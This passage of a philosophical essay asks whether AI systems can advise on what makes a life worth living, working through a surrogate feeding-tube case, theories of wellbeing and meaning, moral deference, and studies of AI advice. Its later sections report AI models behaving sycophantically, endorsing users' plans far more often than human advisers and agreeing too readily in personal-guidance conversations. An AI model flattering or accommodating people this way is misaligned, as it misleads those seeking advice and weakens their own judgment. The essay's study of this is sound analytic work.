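On a desire theory, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils her desires over her whole life. An AI system that knew everything about ethics would therefore still need to know what Ruth wanted before it could say whether the tube would be good for her. The conflict between her remark and her letter also matters here, because both may express desires that count. Critics point out that people are often disappointed when they get what they wanted. Some defenders respond by counting only the desires a person would have if she were well informed, but then someone has to work out what a well-informed Ruth would want.

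The objective account of best interests relies on an objective-list theory of what is good for people. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and often pleasure. Ruth's desires don't determine what is on the list, so a machine could in principle know it as well as anyone. Philosophers defend their lists with arguments and examples, which a machine can also examine. *AI as IA* (2025) predicts that if superintelligent advisers on morality become possible, so will advisers on prudence, meaning what is good for the person asking.

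An AI system that feels nothing could still learn that friendship is good from people who have had friends, much as a man who has never had children can learn that parents' love for their children is valuable. But it would be missing part of the evidence if nobody can know why friendship is good without having had a friend. A different difficulty for an objective-list theory is that it can count something as good for Ruth even if it doesn't appeal to her at all.

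The three theories often agree. If Ruth would enjoy her grandchildren's visits, wanted to keep seeing them and would still have a loving relationship with them, each theory gives a reason to use the tube. But they can disagree about a permanently unconscious patient who had always wanted doctors to keep her alive whatever happened. Treatment could benefit her on a desire theory by fulfilling that wish, but not on a hedonist theory, because she will never feel anything again. An AI system that gave a confident answer would be taking sides between the theories, and should say so.

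### What makes a life meaningful

People who ask what makes life worth living are often asking about meaning. Thaddeus Metz's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Meaning of Life*, treats meaning as a different good from happiness or doing what is right. How comfortable or painful a life is may therefore not show how much meaning it has.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) argues that meaning has both a subjective and an objective condition. It arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. In the myth of Sisyphus, the gods condemn him to roll a stone uphill forever. Wolf considers a version in which they also make him love rolling it. He is happy, but Wolf doubts that loving a pointless task gives his life meaning. A doctor who saves lives but feels no interest in her work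 meets the objective condition but not the subjective one.

For Ruth, the hardest condition to meet may be doing something about what she loves. After the second stroke she might still love her garden, but she could only sit in it. She might do a little more with her grandchildren, if she could listen to them and show that she was pleased. An AI system applying Wolf's account would have to know what Ruth loved, whether it was worth loving, and what she could still do about it.

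Metz's own theory depends less on what a person feels. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), he argued that people give their lives meaning by using their reason to engage positively with the fundamental conditions of human existence. His main examples are moral achievement, discovery and art. On this view, Einstein's work would have given his life meaning even if it had bored him. Ruth may have gained a good deal of meaning from bringing up her children, whether or not she found it fulfilling, but she could probably add little more in her present condition. Metz replied to 13 critics of the book in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (2015).

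Wolf and Metz both think that meaning requires objective value. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, argues that the usual counterexamples to subjective accounts do not show that it does. People who deny that a happy Sisyphus has a meaningful life may only be applying their own values. If there are no objective values, an AI system cannot discover any, and its answer about meaning has to start from someone's attitudes.

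None of these accounts implies that doctors should let a patient die once she can no longer add meaning to her life. She may still enjoy her days, and that pleasure is worth having even if it adds no meaning.

### Worth starting and worth continuing

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth starting or a life worth continuing. He compares this to a film that may be bad enough that you wish you had stayed at home, but not so bad that you walk out.

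The standards differ because someone who already exists has something to lose. A couple who decide against having a child with a severe disability do not deprive anyone of relationships or plans. Ruth has people she loves, and she may want to see what becomes of them. A condition that would make prospective parents hesitate may therefore be no reason for her to stop living.

An AI system could easily confuse these standards. Much of the writing on whether disabled lives are worth living concerns prenatal testing and embryo selection, where no life has yet begun. A model that applied those arguments to Ruth would judge her future too harshly. It could make a similar mistake by relying on healthy people's guesses about life with a disability, since many people with severe disabilities rate their own lives highly.

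Ruth's sister also has to distinguish Ruth's whole life from the part still to come. Her 71 years may have been well worth living even if the next two would not be, and a hard life can end with two good years.

### Taking the answer on trust

Suppose an AI system correctly tells Ruth's sister that the years the tube would give Ruth would be good for Ruth. The sister already relies on the doctors' word for the prognosis, but philosophers disagree about whether people should rely on someone else's word for a moral judgment in the same way.

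Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable instead of thinking the question through, and believes her friend's answer that it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she still does not understand why. For Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, explain it in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. Eleanor might not know whether her friend's answer applies to fish. Hills argues that people need understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others, so they should not rely only on what others tell them.

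Ruth's sister would be in much the same position. If Ruth later developed constant pain, her sister could not tell whether the AI's answer still held, because she would not know what it had depended on. She would have to ask the AI again each time something changed, and she would have few reasons to give Ruth's children if they disagreed with its answer.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why moral deference seems odd when deference about ordinary facts does not. Nobody objects if a man believes that a mushroom is poisonous only because an expert told him. If there are moral facts too, it is not obvious why he shouldn't learn them the same way. One explanation McGrath has explored is that we have trouble identifying moral experts. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser we have to use our own moral judgment,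 which is what we hoped to improve.

Other philosophers think deference is less of a problem. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, which can be sensible and even admirable. A woman who knows that anger is distorting her view of her brother is right to ask someone calmer. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that someone who acts on her own judgment when she knows another person is more likely to be right exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged.

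Enoch's argument fits surrogate decisions well, because Ruth would be harmed most by a mistake. Her sister would find it hard to justify making a worse decision for Ruth by saying that she had understood it better. The argument is weaker when the sister asks what to do with her own life, since she would be risking mainly her own good. But in both cases she needs some reason to think that the AI system judges better than she does, and McGrath's difficulty is that nobody has a set of known correct answers to test it against.

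### Proofs that a machine can check

People can check an AI system's mathematical proof without trusting the system. They can write the proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they intended.

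A program could also check an argument about Ruth:

1. A year of life is good for a person if it contains more pleasure than pain.
2. Ruth's next year would contain more pleasure than pain.
3. So Ruth's next year would be good for her.

The checker would accept this argument because the conclusion follows from the premises. But people who reject hedonism dispute the first premise, and her doctors may be unsure of the second. Mathematicians do not prove their axioms either, but they mostly agree on which ones to use and can say which theorems depend on them. People who disagree about whether pleasure is enough have no agreed starting point.

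A checked proof can leave mathematicians in Eleanor's position, knowing that a theorem is true without understanding why. They may find this unsatisfying. An engineer can still use the theorem safely because its proof has been checked, but Ruth's sister has no comparable guarantee.

### Answers a person has to make her own

Some philosophers think that a correct answer about how to live does a person no good until she accepts it. Dworkin, who also argued for following Margo's directive, held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of values in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. They think each person must discover her own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its value judgments for hers risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good.

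A person can endorse an answer without having worked it out alone. Many people first tried what they now love most because a neighbour kept urging them to. Suppose an AI system tells Ruth's sister that she would find more purpose in life if she taught music again. It may be right, but she can't live for music just because the system suggested it. She has to come to care about it. If she does after a term of teaching, it hardly matters that the idea came from a computer.

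Her endorsement of her new life would mean less if the system had flattered her into it or hidden the disadvantages. One test is whether she would still endorse it if she knew exactly how the system had persuaded her.

Ruth cannot endorse anything in response to new arguments. So someone who thinks endorsement is necessary has to look at what she endorsed while she had capacity, which means returning to the letter.

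These disagreements also affect what kind of adviser developers should build. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) discusses proposals for systems that tell users how to apply their own moral principles to a particular case. This respects people's disagreements, but the system may become an echo chamber, and it cannot help someone whose principles are bad. Leaving moral decisions entirely to AI could weaken people's moral abilities. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a third position, that these systems should question people's assumptions and help them reflect without issuing verdicts. That seems right for someone deciding what to live for, but a surrogate with an hour to decide about a breathing tube may reasonably want a recommendation as well.

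### "What matters most to you?"

James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel's *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026) describes a retired teacher who saw a doctor after an AI symptom checker flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and "favored" an invasive procedure. The teacher was frightened and convinced that there was only one correct choice. The conversation showed that the teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better. Weinstein and Gurel write of the symptom checker: "The AI wasn't wrong. It just didn't know what mattered." Weinstein is a surgeon who works on health at Microsoft, which develops AI systems, and Gurel is a physician who researches AI and patients' decisions.

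Weinstein and Gurel conclude that AI is unable to address the question "What matters most to you?", but their story does not show that. The symptom checker had no information about the grandchildren because nobody had provided it, and the doctor didn't know about them either until talking with the patient. A chatbot could have asked the same question. Weinstein and Gurel's advice that patients ask what information a system lacks about them also suggests that the problem is missing information.

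Another of their stories supports their view better. When they asked a friend with conflicting medical advice what mattered most, the friend paused for a long time. Perhaps the friend had an answer and needed time to find the words, or perhaps there was no answer until the friend had thought about it. In that case, neither an AI system nor a doctor could have known the answer in advance, but either could still have asked a good question and waited.

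An AI system may also influence the answer before anyone asks the question. In *When Medical AI Works Well*, the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026) argues that an AI recommendation can make one choice look prudent and the others careless, so that patients and doctors feel they must justify choosing otherwise. The teacher's conviction that there was one correct choice fits this description.

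In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how models respond when told what a patient values. He used two cases from the records of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient had cancer and the other had chest discomfort. Each case came with one of 12 statements of the patient's values, such as that quality of life mattered more than length, or with no stated preference. Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials, and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5.

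| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average shift when told the patient's values | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

The models could use the information Basu gave them, but not reliably. Their replies acknowledged the patient's values in every trial, even when their recommendations barely changed, so a patient cannot tell from a sympathetic reply whether her values made any difference. She could check by entering the opposite values and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

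Basu writes that the shifts were 3 to 7 per cent of the largest possible, but they were 13 to 27 per cent on his own index. Even the higher figures may understate how responsive some models were, because the index divides every shift by four points, and a model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative. The study is also too small to rank the models, with two cases and one run of each version, and all four models are older than the best models of late 2026.

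The ratings with no stated preference support Weinstein and Gurel's argument better than the teacher's story does. A patient who says nothing about her values still gets a recommendation, and how aggressive the recommended treatment is may depend on which company's model her doctor uses.

### How people judge the advice

Several experiments have compared AI advice with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. In one, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his, according to Scientific American.

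Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from the column and advice from GPT-4, which had been given one of Appiah's replies as a model of his style. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose to have advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27 per cent of cases. The second group read both Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, labelled by author, and found the AI's more useful in 47 per cent of cases. The third group read both without labels and preferred the AI's in 54 per cent.

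The rise from 27 to 47 per cent may be partly due to the change of question, since preferring an adviser is different from finding a piece of advice more useful. The rise from 47 to 54 per cent is better evidence that people rate advice lower when they know it comes from AI, because those two groups answered the same question about the same texts. *A moral Turing test* similarly found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

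None of this shows that the AI's advice was correct. Readers judged it by their own moral views and may also have been judging the prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues' pilot study included 17 scholars and clergy with expertise in ethics, but those who compared the two directly chose the AI's advice 55.5 per cent of the time, too close to half for such a small group to show a real preference. The dilemmas concerned matters such as infidelity or moving someone's unattended beach gear. An adviser could be sensible about those and still have nothing useful to say about whether Ruth's life is worth prolonging.

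Reasons may matter less to people than Hills would like. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it gave reasons. The paper suggests that people faced with a dilemma welcome any way to resolve it.

In a November 2026 experiment, people thought highly of AI advice but did not seem to act on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking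 to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The results don't rule out that AI advice lowered donations by as much as £10.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised people and suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers. They think it was accommodating the people it talked to. It endorsed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to defer to such a system, because if Ruth's sister and Ruth's son each asked it about the feeding tube, it might agree with both.

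### Handing over the judgment

People already ask AI systems what to do with their lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and classified about 38,000 of them, or 6 per cent, as requests for personal guidance. Most concerned health, careers, relationships or money. Claude was sycophantic, agreeing with or praising the user too readily, in 9 per cent of these conversations. It was sycophantic in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, where questions about the purpose of life are likely to come up. These figures are approximate because another version of Claude graded the conversations. Anthropic says that a later model, trained partly on examples of this problem, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship conversations.

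Some people turn to AI because they have nobody else to ask. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which people said they used it to think about life's purpose or to interpret religious texts. Others distrusted it, and one warned against relying on it to learn what Islam permits.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 60 per cent of a control group who had only talked about their hobbies, which suggests that "following advice" often meant something fairly minor. By then, the advice group's well-being was no higher than the control group's.

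Following an AI's advice about a career is different from letting it decide what matters. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for users who delegated moral judgments, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI. They described such conversations as having "value judgment distortion potential". In mild cases, a user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion but still decided for herself. In moderate cases, she regularly relied on it for verdicts, such as whether she was a good person. In severe cases, she systematically left moral judgment to it. Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe.

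A service with 100 million conversations a day and the same rates would have about 48,000 severe ones daily. But the estimates depend on another Claude model's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of those ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That is a weak test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

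The users in these conversations mostly wanted verdicts on other people, such as whether a partner was manipulative, or on their own behaviour. They asked for them repeatedly and seldom argued with the answers. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in the sample showing that a user had adopted values that were not her own. They warn that this is weak evidence, because users whose values have shifted may not notice, or may notice but never go back and tell the chatbot.

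Users' ratings are not a reliable warning either. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received approving ratings more often than usual. Approval was lower than usual only when there were signs, such as expressions of regret, that a user had judged or acted against her own values. Models trained to win immediate approval could therefore encourage people to hand over judgments they would later wish they had made themselves.
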